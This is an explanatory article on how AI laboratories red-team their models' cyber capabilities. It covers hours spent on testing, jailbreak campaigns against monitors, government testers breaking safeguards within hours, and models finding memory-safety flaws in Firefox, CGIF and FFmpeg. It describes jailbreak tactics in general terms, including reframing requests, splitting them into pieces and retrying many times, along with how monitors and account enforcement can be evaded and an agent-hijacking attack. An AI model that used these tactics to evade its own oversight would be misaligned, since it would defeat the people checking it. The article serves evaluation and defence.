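# Red-teaming programmes for AI cyber capabilities: hours, reports and new software vulnerabilities

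## What do cyber red teams at AI laboratories do?

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out where it fails. Computer security took the term from the military, and AI laboratories now use it for tests of their own models. Current language models can read large bodies of source code, run security tools and work on a task for many hours. Before releasing one, a laboratory wants to know whether a user could persuade it to help break into a computer system, and how well it could hack without safeguards. These questions need separate tests, but the term "cyber red teaming" covers both.

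In safeguard testing, people and automated attackers try to get a model with safeguards to give cyber help that its developer's policy forbids. A tester might ask for a program that steals passwords and, if the model refuses, present the same request as a classroom exercise or split it into harmless-looking steps. If this works, the tester has found a weakness in the laboratory's own product, which the laboratory can fix by retraining the model or adjusting the filters around it. The most serious result is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets forbidden answers consistently across a whole set of test requests.

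In vulnerability search, staff or partners give the model the source code of other people's software, such as a web browser, and ask it to find vulnerabilities (flaws that someone could use to break the software's security) that nobody has reported before. A success is evidence of both the model's skill and a defect in the software. The laboratory usually cannot repair the defect itself, so it has to tell the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software, and wait for a fix.

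Testers normally turn off a model's safeguards when they measure its hacking skill, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. They leave the safeguards on when testing the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's models ran in cyber evaluations without the safeguards that ship with the released versions, and describes this as standard.

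OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release of a coding model that February, covers both attacks on safeguards and the search for new software bugs. Red teamers spent 3,526 hours over two campaigns attacking the monitor that screens the model's conversations. One campaign produced 279 reports, each claiming that the monitor had let something through. Neither figure measures the search for software bugs. A government institute used the same model for that search and found some new bugs. OpenAI did not say how many, but reported that the work took at least 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and tens of hours of analysis.

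The word "report" is just as ambiguous in a vulnerability search. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) counts 112 unique reports that Anthropic sent to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. These were test cases that made Firefox misbehave, and some turned out to have no bearing on security. The figure of 112 is not comparable with 279, which counts gaps in a filter.

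Reported hours also measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the Astra model needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a browser. This is the elapsed time while the model ran, with up to 64 subordinate copies of itself available to share the work, and it doesn't include the time supervising staff spent. The figure for jailbreak testing of the same release, about 200,000 GPU-hours, counts only the processor time used by the model under attack.

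"Vulnerability" can mean a gap in an AI system's protections against misuse or an ordinary software security flaw. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), British government testers filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, all about ways round the company's protections against biological misuse. American testers found two software security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They combined these flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, so their attack targeted both the software and the AI. It worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers that the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

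### The vocabulary of flaws

Many of the bugs in this field are memory-safety bugs. In languages such as C and C++, the programmer decides by hand which stretch of memory holds which data, and a mistake can let the program read or write where it should not. Google Project Zero (2024), a team of bug hunters, described a "stack buffer underflow" in SQLite, a widely used database engine, where the program could access memory just before the start of the area set aside for it. In a buffer overflow, the program goes past the end of that area. In a use-after-free bug, the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, by which time an attacker may have filled it with their own data. The first bug Ben Asher and colleagues found in Firefox was a use-after-free, which their model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported after twenty minutes of exploration.

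An exploit is code or input that makes use of a flaw, and writing one can be far harder than finding the flaw. Ben Asher and colleagues asked Claude to turn the Firefox flaws into exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000, produced two successes. Both worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which limits what a compromised part of the program can reach. The gap between finding flaws and exploiting them has since narrowed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* reported that, a month later, Anthropic announced a model that could build working exploits for every major operating system and browser.

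A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people responsible for fixing it. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with an N-day, a flaw that is already public and patched on some machines but not on others. An N-day can be more dangerous than a zero-day because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. The difference also matters when interpreting test results, because a model's training data may include an N-day but cannot include a true zero-day.

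Security researchers had automated tools for finding bugs long before language models. The best known is fuzzing, which feeds a program masses of generated input, much of it invalid, to try to make it crash. Fuzzing doesn't require understanding the program, so it takes few resources to run, but it can miss a flaw that only a very particular input triggers. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* describes such a flaw in GhostScript, a utility that processes PDF files. Claude found nothing by fuzzing or reading the code, so it went through the project's past changes and found a flaw that could crash the program.

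To show that a flaw is real, the finder supplies a proof of concept, a file or short program that triggers it. It does not have to be an exploit; an input that reliably crashes the software is often enough. Axios reported that Claude wrote a proof of concept for a flaw in CGIF, a tool that handles GIF images, without being asked. Maintainers value such evidence. Mozilla's engineers told Anthropic that they trusted its reports because each came with a minimal test case, a detailed proof of concept and a candidate patch.

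A severity rating grades how bad the consequences would be. Mozilla uses words for its ratings, and it rated 14 of the 22 vulnerabilities from the Firefox project "high". CVSS, a common numerical scale, runs from 0 to 10. IT-Administrator's *KI baut Zero-Click-Exploit für den Linux-Kernel* describes a flaw in Linux's networking code, found with an unreleased Anthropic model, that scored 9.8. An attacker could exploit it remotely, without a password or any action by the machine's user, and gain full control. The score would be lower if any of those conditions did not hold.

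### Who does the testing

Anthropic's best-known testers are its Frontier Red Team, led by Logan Graham. The team's web page, *Frontier Red Team*, describes its work as stress-testing AI systems to learn the full extent of their abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Earlier projects on Anthropic's red-team blog include an experiment with a robot dog and a shop that Claude ran in the company's office. The team's published cybersecurity work consists largely of searching for vulnerabilities and measuring skill, and it recently opened a scanning service that open-source projects can sign up for. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* defines red-teaming as deliberate attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The term is commonly used that way, but the definition does not fit what Graham's team did with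 Firefox.

OpenAI's own staff do both jobs. Internal security experts supervised Astra's searches for new flaws. They could step in for safety and to check results, but could not offer the model ideas or steer it away from dead ends. In the safeguard testing, much of the attacking is automated. Attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, generate jailbreak attempts. Internal testers can also read the target model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which an outside attacker would not see. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra's safeguards. They had less access than the internal testers, but learned which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt.

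Google's Big Sleep only searches for vulnerabilities. The name refers to both an AI agent and the team behind it, a collaboration between Project Zero and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The agent grew out of Naptime, an earlier system that the researchers had tried on benchmark problems. The SQLite bug was its first find in real software, and SQLite's developers fixed it on the day they received the report, in October 2024. Google's *A summer of security* presents the agent as a tool that helps defenders find unknown flaws before attackers can use them.

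Specialist firms add a third kind of work, measuring models' skill on prepared problems, which feeds into the other two. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, sets challenges in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". For GPT-5.3-Codex, these covered finding and exploiting flaws, attacking simulated networks and evading detection. Pattern Labs did comparable work with Anthropic on the Claude 4 models in 2025. Irregular's newer tests include real software and hardware, so they can also uncover new flaws. Astra solved some of them using zero-days, which Irregular is now reporting to the makers.

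Two government bodies also test models, under voluntary agreements with the companies: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On GPT-5.3-Codex, UK AISI attacked the safeguards and produced a universal jailbreak, while CAISI measured the model's skill and used the model to find the new bugs mentioned above. These bodies can get much more access than a customer. In the work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed and switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. UK AISI's working time therefore underestimates how long an attacker without those privileges would need.

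### The layers of cyber safeguards

Cyber safeguards are difficult to design because legitimate and criminal work look alike. Someone hired to test a company's network by breaking into it needs much the same help as a criminal intruder. OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.3-Codex therefore sorts requests into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use (such as large-scale scanning or complex exploitation), and harmful actions (such as stealing credentials from somebody else's system). Several layers of safeguards enforce the policy.

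The first step is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to help with legitimate security work and to decline, or answer only in part, requests that go too far. The model can judge a request only from the conversation, so a user may be able to get past it by lying about who they are.

Automated monitors therefore check the exchange from outside. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier picks out anything to do with cybersecurity and passes it to a second, slower model that reasons about which category it belongs to. On deliberately hard examples, this second monitor caught 77.8% of the forbidden user prompts and 88.8% of the forbidden answers. Nearly two in three of its flags on prompts were false alarms, as were about three in four of its flags on answers. OpenAI accepted these errors in order to miss less forbidden content. Instead of ending the conversation, the system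 may send risky requests to an older model with weaker hacking skills, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page. For Astra, the company also uses classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes and pause the answer for a separate check.

Account enforcement is based on a user's activity across conversations. Someone who splits an attack into innocent-looking pieces may get each piece past the monitor, but the pieces accumulate in the account's record. Reviewers can then warn the user, restrict the account or close it. With Astra, OpenAI can also switch a suspect account to a stricter setting in which the model refuses most dual-use work.

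The last layer gives wider access to defenders the company has vetted. OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program, and at first it gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners and open-source developers. The access setting can greatly change test results, so a score for hacking skill means little unless the reader knows which setting was used. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the setting for vetted defenders.

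Results for safeguards also need careful reading, because a test may cover one layer or the whole stack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cyber jailbreaks for the model alone, without a monitor, against 59% for the previous model. Red teamers spent most of the 3,526 hours on GPT-5.3-Codex testing the monitor and earlier versions of it attached to earlier models.

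### Why laboratories publish the results

Most of these figures come from system cards, which laboratories publish alongside a new model to describe the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A system card has to support the decision to release the model. Vulnerability search and skill tests help to establish how dangerous the model could be. At OpenAI, they help determine whether it counts as "High" or "Critical" in cybersecurity. Safeguard testing then has to show that the protections are good enough for a model at that level.

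OpenAI sets out the full case in an internal safeguards report for its Safety Advisory Group and leadership. The public card summarises that report and leaves out details that might help an attacker. The process can hold a model back, as it did when OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the protections. It can also allow a launch despite known weaknesses. Testers found universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor, but OpenAI judged that these did not need to prevent the launch, partly because the other layers of protection remained. That judgement may well have been right, but OpenAI also chose the tests, paid for most of them and wrote the public account.

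Reports of vulnerability searches also serve other purposes. The Firefox article urges developers to fix their software while defenders still have the advantage, mentions a new Anthropic security product and invites readers to apply for jobs. It also records real bugs that Mozilla confirmed and fixed, which are stronger evidence than a laboratory's own score. Such confirmation takes time to become public because laboratories withhold details until a fix is out or a deadline has passed. Anthropic will shorten its deadline for serious flaws in January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. OpenAI has not named the browser or the operating system that Astra broke into, so for now outsiders have only the company's description of its most striking result.

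## How many hours go into testing cyber safeguards, and what do testers report?

Red teamers spent 3,526 hours testing the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex in December 2025 and January 2026, enough work to occupy about ten people full time for those two months. OpenAI divided the work into a universal-jailbreak campaign and a policy-coverage campaign, in which testers looked for individual pieces of forbidden content that the monitor failed to block. In both, the monitor was on and could block prompts as well as answers.

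### What counted as a finding

For the universal-jailbreak campaign, OpenAI gave the testers six forbidden requests. It had first checked that a version of GPT-5.3-Codex with no safety training and no blocking would give answers that broke the policy. Without this check, a tester could mistake a model's inability to help with an attack for a working safeguard. A complete universal jailbreak had to produce forbidden content on all six requests, and a partial one on at least four. Another model, GPT-5.2-thinking, graded the submissions. OpenAI had run a similar campaign in 2025, when 16 experienced participants looked for universal jailbreaks of ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards.

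In the policy-coverage campaign, a tester only had to report an example of a forbidden prompt or answer that the monitor had let through (a false negative). The example did not have to be part of a method that worked on anything else. Expert labellers checked each report, and OpenAI counted it only if two of them agreed.

The table gives OpenAI's counts and the rates that follow from them.

| | Universal-jailbreak campaign | Policy-coverage campaign |
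|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1,375 | 2,151 |
| Submissions or reports | 21 | 279 |
| Accepted findings | 6 complete, 14 partial | 132 false negatives |
| Hours per submission or report | 65 | 7.7 |
| Hours per accepted finding | 229 per complete jailbreak; 69 if partial ones count too | 16 |
| Share accepted | 29% complete; 95% including partial | 47% |

### What the rates mean

The 229 hours per complete jailbreak is an average over everyone who took part, including testers who found nothing. OpenAI noticed that more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks sooner, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. It calls this observation anecdotal and does not publish hours for each group. If the observation is correct, a capable attacker would need fewer than 229 hours, and a weak one might never succeed.

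Twenty of the 21 submissions worked at least partly. Testers probably sent in a method only after seeing it work, so the number of submissions is a poor guide to how many methods they tried. OpenAI doesn't say how much the six complete jailbreaks differed. Six variations on one idea would be less worrying than six unrelated methods, because a single fix might stop them all.

In the policy-coverage campaign, labellers confirmed 132 reports, fewer than half of the total. The other 147 may still have had some value. Both labellers may have thought the content was allowed, or they may have disagreed. OpenAI accepts that experts can differ over borderline cases even when they use the same categories. Because two labellers had to agree, doubtful cases were left out, so 132 is probably a cautious count of the misses that testers found.

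It does not give the monitor's miss rate, however, because the testers were looking for failures and OpenAI doesn't report how many forbidden prompts and answers the monitor blocked during the testing. The company's separate test of the monitor on deliberately hard examples is a better guide. Those examples included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had failed to catch, so the miss rate on ordinary traffic may be lower.

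The system also changed during testing. The testers began with GPT-5.2-thinking and ended with GPT-5.2-Codex, both older than the model that OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI also changed the monitor's settings a few times. The company thought that a newer model could change some results, but probably not by much. It has since revised its policy on forbidden content, so some of the 132 misses might now be allowed, and some content that the labellers passed might now be forbidden.

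OpenAI said it would fix the jailbreaks, and it kept the examples from the policy-coverage campaign as a new test set for the monitor. It concluded that the monitor still needed hardening and that the campaigns demonstrated "a high level of effort necessary to bypass this component". The claim about effort is hard to reconcile with the results of UK AISI's attempt.

### UK AISI's tests

UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours of manual work. The testers had early access to the model, with the monitor on and blocking. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak got forbidden content for about 78% of a set of requests that OpenAI supplied (a pass@200 score of 0.778).

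A method that rarely works on a single try can still score well if it gets 200 tries. Suppose every request is equally hard and each try has the same independent chance of success, *p*. The chance of at least one success in 200 tries is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^200, which reaches 0.778 when *p* is about 0.0075, or one success in 133 tries. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the method probably succeeded quickly on some and never on others, but the score is still compatible with a method that nearly always fails on a single try. Under the rules of OpenAI's campaign, the method might have counted as only a partial jailbreak, since 78% lies between four requests in six and all six.

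Someone who repeats a forbidden request 200 times is also easier to notice, and OpenAI was relying partly on account enforcement to stop users who got past the other safeguards. A test that checks only whether the model eventually gives the forbidden answer doesn't measure how far an attacker would get before losing the account.

UK AISI's ten hours and the campaign's 229 are not directly comparable. Ten hours is how long one expert team took to succeed once, whereas 229 hours is all participants' time divided by six successes. UK AISI had also worked with earlier Codex models and GPT-5.2-thinking, and the ten hours don't include any time it spent learning from them. The ten hours still seem a better guide to what a skilled and experienced attacker would need, because an average that includes unsuccessful beginners makes the safeguards look stronger than they are against the people OpenAI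 most needs to stop.

UK AISI took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in sessions where the model worked through a task over many turns. OpenAI doesn't say how many retries this took. The jailbreak had more complete coverage than the one for GPT-5.3-Codex and took less time to find.

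Attackers also had more to gain from breaking the safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a separate skills test in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is better evidence about poorly protected networks than about well-defended ones.

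After UK AISI reported the jailbreak, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not verify the final setup because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI also ran campaigns with outside red teamers, who tried serious misuse requests, some of which required long sequences of actions. The company reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from these campaigns, but does not say how many hours the testing took or how many jailbreaks it found. The result is useful evidence that OpenAI had fixed the problems it knew about, but it does not show what UK AISI could have found in another six hours.

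UK AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6, released in July, over several rounds. In each round it reported jailbreaks to OpenAI, which improved the safeguards before UK AISI tried again. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some allowed the model to carry out long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

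By this stage, UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker has none of this access. The short times suggest that fixing jailbreaks as they came in had not made new ones hard to find for a skilled team with this much access. Because of that access, the times don't prove that the safeguards failed to improve between February and July.

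### From six requests to whole tasks

A jailbreak that gets six forbidden answers may be of little use to someone who wants to break into a system, because an attack can involve hundreds of interactions with software tools and the safeguards could block any of them. Some jailbreaks also make the model worse at the work, and an attacker who gets past the safeguards gains very little from broken code.

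For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first screened jailbreaks by checking whether they produced forbidden answers to several requests. It then tried the jailbreaks on longer tasks from CyberGym and ExploitBench, two benchmarks that measure practical cyber skills. It gave the highest priority to methods that worked over a long series of actions.

OpenAI published results for the best universal jailbreak from its own automated testing. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards in place, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI added further protections, the success rate fell to 0%.

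The 10.0% figure means that blocking stopped about seven-eighths of what the model could otherwise have done for the attacker. This reduction is substantial, but an attacker with many possible targets may need only a few successes. The 0% figure is encouraging, but it applies only to one attack that OpenAI had already studied and strengthened its safeguards against.

OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 also had gaps. On the company's own set of difficult examples, it caught 80.6% of the cyber content it should have flagged. OpenAI used a different set for GPT-5.3-Codex, so comparing the two results cannot show whether the monitor improved.

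Tighter safeguards also block some legitimate work. OpenAI says its safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and it lets users retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. Jailbreak counts do not measure how much legitimate work is blocked. A laboratory could therefore improve its red-teaming results by blocking nearly everything related to security, but defenders would lose a useful tool.

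For GPT-5.5, OpenAI separately asked its Cyber Frontier Risk Council, a group of outside advisers, where the safeguards might obstruct defensive work. The advisers thought that many kinds of authorised vulnerability research should remain available, as long as people worked on their own software, open-source code or laboratory systems and produced only defensive results. They also identified advanced work that might be too sensitive for general users but that verified defenders still needed.

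### Machine effort

The automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 took more than 700,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI gives this total in A100 equivalents, the time the work would take on Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI processor. It would take about 80 years on one A100, or about a month on a thousand.

Automated attackers can test far more variations than a person could type, but their 700,000 hours are not equivalent to the 3,526 hours of human work. OpenAI does not say how many jailbreaks the automated search produced, so its hours per jailbreak cannot be compared with the human figure of 229. The company also does not say how much of the search went to cyber safeguards rather than biological ones.

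UK AISI found universal jailbreaks within hours despite the size of OpenAI's search. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the search it had finished before each of UK AISI's rounds, so the comparison is rough. The result is still a reason to doubt that a large amount of computing can replace a few good testers.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI for more than a month, starting on 3 June, using both manual and automated methods. Like UK AISI, they could read the monitor's reasoning and see how the classifiers responded. They already knew OpenAI's policies and safeguards from working with the company on earlier releases. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch, but does not say how many there were or how many hours the testers worked.

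OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by replaying old jailbreaks, trying systematic variations and running automated searches for new methods. Neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor the variations produced any exploits that counted as successes on ExploitBench. The automated searches found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these jailbreaks and says it is still testing those protections.

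The roughly 200,000 GPU-hours reported for Astra cover only one measured part of the testing and leave out the attackers' own computing, so the total may not have fallen from the 700,000 reported for GPT-5.6. OpenAI says that newer attackers such as GPT-Red do more with the same amount of computing, so the test could have become harder even if the total fell.

A test that gave several models the same prompts provides better evidence of progress. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to produce Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise patterns in one attacker's prompts.

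A persistent attacker can still succeed against a model that refuses more than 90% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker can learn from each refusal. OpenAI therefore runs another test in which attackers adapt over several turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. Attacks should be harder against the released product with the monitor in place.

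The four private organisations that tested Astra found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a method had to get the model to do things that the policy was meant to block, and OpenAI then used ExploitBench to check whether the model could still do the work well. In the earlier campaign on GPT-5.3-Codex, a method qualified if it got forbidden answers to six requests. Some of the six complete jailbreaks found then might not have qualified under the later rules, so the fall from six to zero does not by itself measure an improvement in the safeguards.

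OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for Astra does not include a result from UK AISI, which had broken the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It is a good sign that the private organisations had no qualifying findings, but a failed attempt by UK AISI to break Astra's safeguards would be more convincing. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks.

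## How does a model search for an unknown vulnerability?

A vulnerability search starts with a copy of somebody else's software and a short request to find a flaw in it. Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview a one-paragraph request and, for almost every flaw it found, did not intervene afterwards. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers chose the programs, divided up the work and checked the answers.

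### From target to report

The researchers mostly chose open-source programs and concentrated on memory-safety bugs. These bugs usually occur in C and C++, which operating systems, browsers and other critical software rely on heavily. People have audited much of this code so often that few easy bugs remain, and finding a new one is therefore better evidence of skill. Memory errors are also easy to confirm, which is partly why the published results lean towards this kind of flaw.

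The testers put each program and its source code in a container, a software environment isolated from the internet and other systems. The model worked through Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets it read files and run commands. In earlier tests with Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues also supplied fuzzers and debuggers (which pause a program so that the user can inspect its memory). They gave the model no instructions for using these tools, to see what it could do without specialised help.

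Isolation keeps a failed experiment from damaging anything outside the container. But a test copy can be easier to attack than the real product, as the weakened copy of Firefox was.

A large program may have thousands of files, so the model first scores each one from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. A file that processes raw data from the internet, or decides whether a user may log in, gets a 5. The researchers then start many copies of the model, called agents, and work through the files from the highest score down. They ask each agent to concentrate on a different file, because hundreds of agents might otherwise report the same bug.

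The method depends on sensible scores, since a file with a low score may never be assigned an agent. But running many agents makes it practical to examine code that human experts would skip because they assume somebody has already checked it. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system after several hours of scanning hundreds of files.

An agent reads its file and looks for an assumption that might fail, such as that incoming data will always fit in the space set aside for it. It then runs the program on an input that should break the assumption. If the program runs normally, the agent can use a debugger or add code that prints what the program is doing, and then revise or drop its hypothesis. Finally, it reports either that it found no bug or that it found one, with a proof of concept and instructions for reproducing the problem.

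A memory checker then confirms the result. The researchers used AddressSanitizer, which adds extra checks to a program during compilation. It places forbidden zones around blocks of memory and stops the program if an instruction touches one. This also catches errors that would not otherwise crash the program. People can see whether the checker has reported an error without following the model's argument.

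One flaw can cause crashes on many inputs, so Claude also removes duplicate crashes and puts the most serious first. Separate searches can also find the same flaw. Tom's Hardware describes a researcher, Anand, who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten other people had already reported it over six weeks. He and a colleague concluded that bug hunters using language models were converging on the same flaws. This is only an anecdote, but if the same thing happens in open-source software, adding up different laboratories' findings would count some flaws more than once.

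Next, a fresh agent is given the report and asked to confirm that the bug is real and interesting. This step removes bugs that are technically valid but would affect hardly anyone. In the Mythos Preview search, both agents ran on the same model and may miss the same mistakes, so the second agent's confirmation is weaker evidence than an error from AddressSanitizer.

The last step is to report the vulnerability to the maintainer, preferably with a fix. Anthropic's researchers validated the first findings from Opus 4.6 and wrote the patches by hand, then brought in outside help as the number of findings grew. According to Anthropic (2026), security firms now reproduce and rate many of the findings before reporting them, while others go to maintainers without that check. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript* reprints a report from one of these firms, Trail of Bits, which sent Ghostscript's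 maintainers an analysis, a proof of concept and a patch for each of six flaws.

### Ghostscript and OpenSC

Carlini and Lucas's team illustrated the method with three of the more than 500 flaws they attributed to Opus 4.6. They chose cases they thought showed the advantages of language models over other tools, so the three probably show the model doing better than it typically does.

After fuzzing and reading the code failed to reveal a vulnerability in Ghostscript, Claude found an old security-related change and examined what the programmers had altered. It then looked for other places that called the same function, in case the programmers had left one unprotected. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the resulting flaw to a missing bounds check, a test that a position lies inside the allocated memory. Claude confirmed its guess by making a file that crashed Ghostscript.

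In variant analysis, security researchers use a past fix to look for similar bugs. The fix shows what kind of mistake the programmers made and where they might have made it again. This gives much more guidance than an instruction to look for bugs. The approach only works if there is an earlier fix to learn from.

OpenSC is a set of tools for reading and managing smart cards. Fuzzing and a first reading of the code failed here too, so Claude searched for functions that programmers often misuse. One was strcat, which adds one piece of text to the end of another without checking that the result fits. Claude found several uses of strcat in a row and concluded that the combined text could overflow its buffer. Existing fuzzers had rarely run this code because the program reaches it only when many conditions hold.

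Carlini and colleagues described all three flaws as patched. In *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, posted to a security mailing list two weeks later, on 20 February 2026, Malcolm (2026) reported finding what appeared to be the three fixes in the projects' code. CGIF had released a version containing its fix, but Ghostscript and OpenSC had not, so their ordinary users were still waiting. None of the flaws seemed to have a CVE, and Malcolm wondered whether the maintainers disagreed with Anthropic about how important they were.

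Schwartz (2026), a developer at the Linux project Gentoo, was more sceptical about OpenSC in *Re*, a reply on the same list. He quoted a comment from the proposed change, whose writer called strcat a magnet for static analysis tools (which examine code without running it) and suggested replacing it with a "safe" alternative. Schwartz took this to mean that the developers thought the change was pointless and made it only to stop the reports.

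The comment doesn't prove Schwartz's point. A developer can be tired of complaints about strcat and still have a real overflow to fix, and Carlini and colleagues say they validated every bug before reporting it. But Schwartz is right that accepting a patch is different from confirming a vulnerability. Replacing strcat is easy and harmless, so a busy maintainer might do it without checking whether an attacker could have exploited the old code.

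### The CGIF overflow

CGIF is an encoder that turns pixels into GIF images, according to the cgif project page. GIF uses a compression method called LZW, which replaces repeated sequences of pixels with single codes. The encoder starts with a dictionary that has one code for each colour. Each time it outputs a code for a sequence, it adds a slightly longer sequence to the dictionary, so that one code can replace the longer sequence if it comes up again.

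The dictionary cannot grow indefinitely. Almost all GIF encoders empty it when it reaches 4,096 entries, according to *flexiGIF*, a page about GIF compression. Before starting again, the encoder outputs a "clear" code so that the program opening the image empties its dictionary too.

CGIF had to set aside memory for the codes before it knew how many there would be. Its formula allowed for one code per pixel, the most the picture itself could need, plus a clear code at the start and a marker at the end. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026) reports that the formula left out the additional clear codes that CGIF outputs whenever the dictionary fills up.

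CGIF's buffer had room for one code per pixel, plus two codes that every image needed. Compression could save codes by using one code for several pixels, but the encoder added a clear code each time it emptied a full dictionary. CGIF therefore wrote past the end of the buffer if these clear codes outnumbered the codes that compression had saved.

In an image with 256 colours and 100,000 pixels, the colours and two control codes occupy 258 dictionary entries, which leaves 3,838 free. If compression saves nothing, the encoder outputs one code per pixel and fills the dictionary about 26 times. It then writes 100,028 codes into space for 100,002, so the last 26 go into memory that belongs to something else.

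A rough calculation shows that random noise would not trigger the flaw, even though it is hard to compress. With 256 colours there are 65,536 possible pairs of neighbouring pixels. When the dictionary has gained *k* new entries, the chance that the next pair is already there is about *k*/65,536. Adding up these chances as *k* rises to 3,838 gives roughly 112 matches. Each match saves one code, and emptying the dictionary adds only one, so random noise leaves CGIF with more than 100 spare places each time the dictionary fills. An ordinary picture repeats itself much more and leaves far more. To cause an overflow, an image has to repeat itself much less than random noise does.

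A simple fuzzer is very unlikely to produce such an image. More advanced, coverage-guided fuzzers keep any input that makes the program run new code, then make further changes to it. This doesn't help much with CGIF, because any image complicated enough to fill the dictionary already runs the code that empties it, without causing an overflow. After that, an image that leaves 100 spare places runs no more new code than one that leaves 1,000, so the fuzzer is no more likely to keep it. As Carlini and colleagues point out, tests could have run every line of CGIF and taken every branch without finding the flaw.

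The researchers say Claude saw from the algorithm that the "compressed" data could become larger than the original, and then used this to build a proof of concept. The proof of concept surprised them more than the discovery itself.

Anthropic's later record of the flaw differs from that account. It lists Mythos Preview as the finder instead of Opus 4.6, gives static analysis as the method, and notes that nobody has yet reproduced the flaw by running the program. Anthropic entered the case in its tracking system on 29 March, more than two months after the fix, so some of these details could be wrong. The flaw was almost certainly real, because the formula is visibly missing a term and a patch came out on the day of the report, 19 January. The case is weaker evidence of what Opus 4.6 could do because Anthropic's documents differ on which model found the flaw and whether it produced a working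 test.

### What fuzzers and static analysis can reach

Fuzzers can try enormous numbers of inputs, and every crash comes with an input that reproduces it. But they had missed another flaw, which Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, where 65,535 meant "no slice". Real video has only a few slices per frame, but an attacker could make a frame with 65,536 of them, so that one slice had the reserved number. FFmpeg would then mistake an empty position for part of that slice and write outside its memory.

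The flaw had been there for 16 years, in one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. A fuzzer that changes video files at random is unlikely to produce a frame with tens of thousands of slices. Someone reading the code can notice that the slice counter has no upper limit and so can exceed the table's limit.

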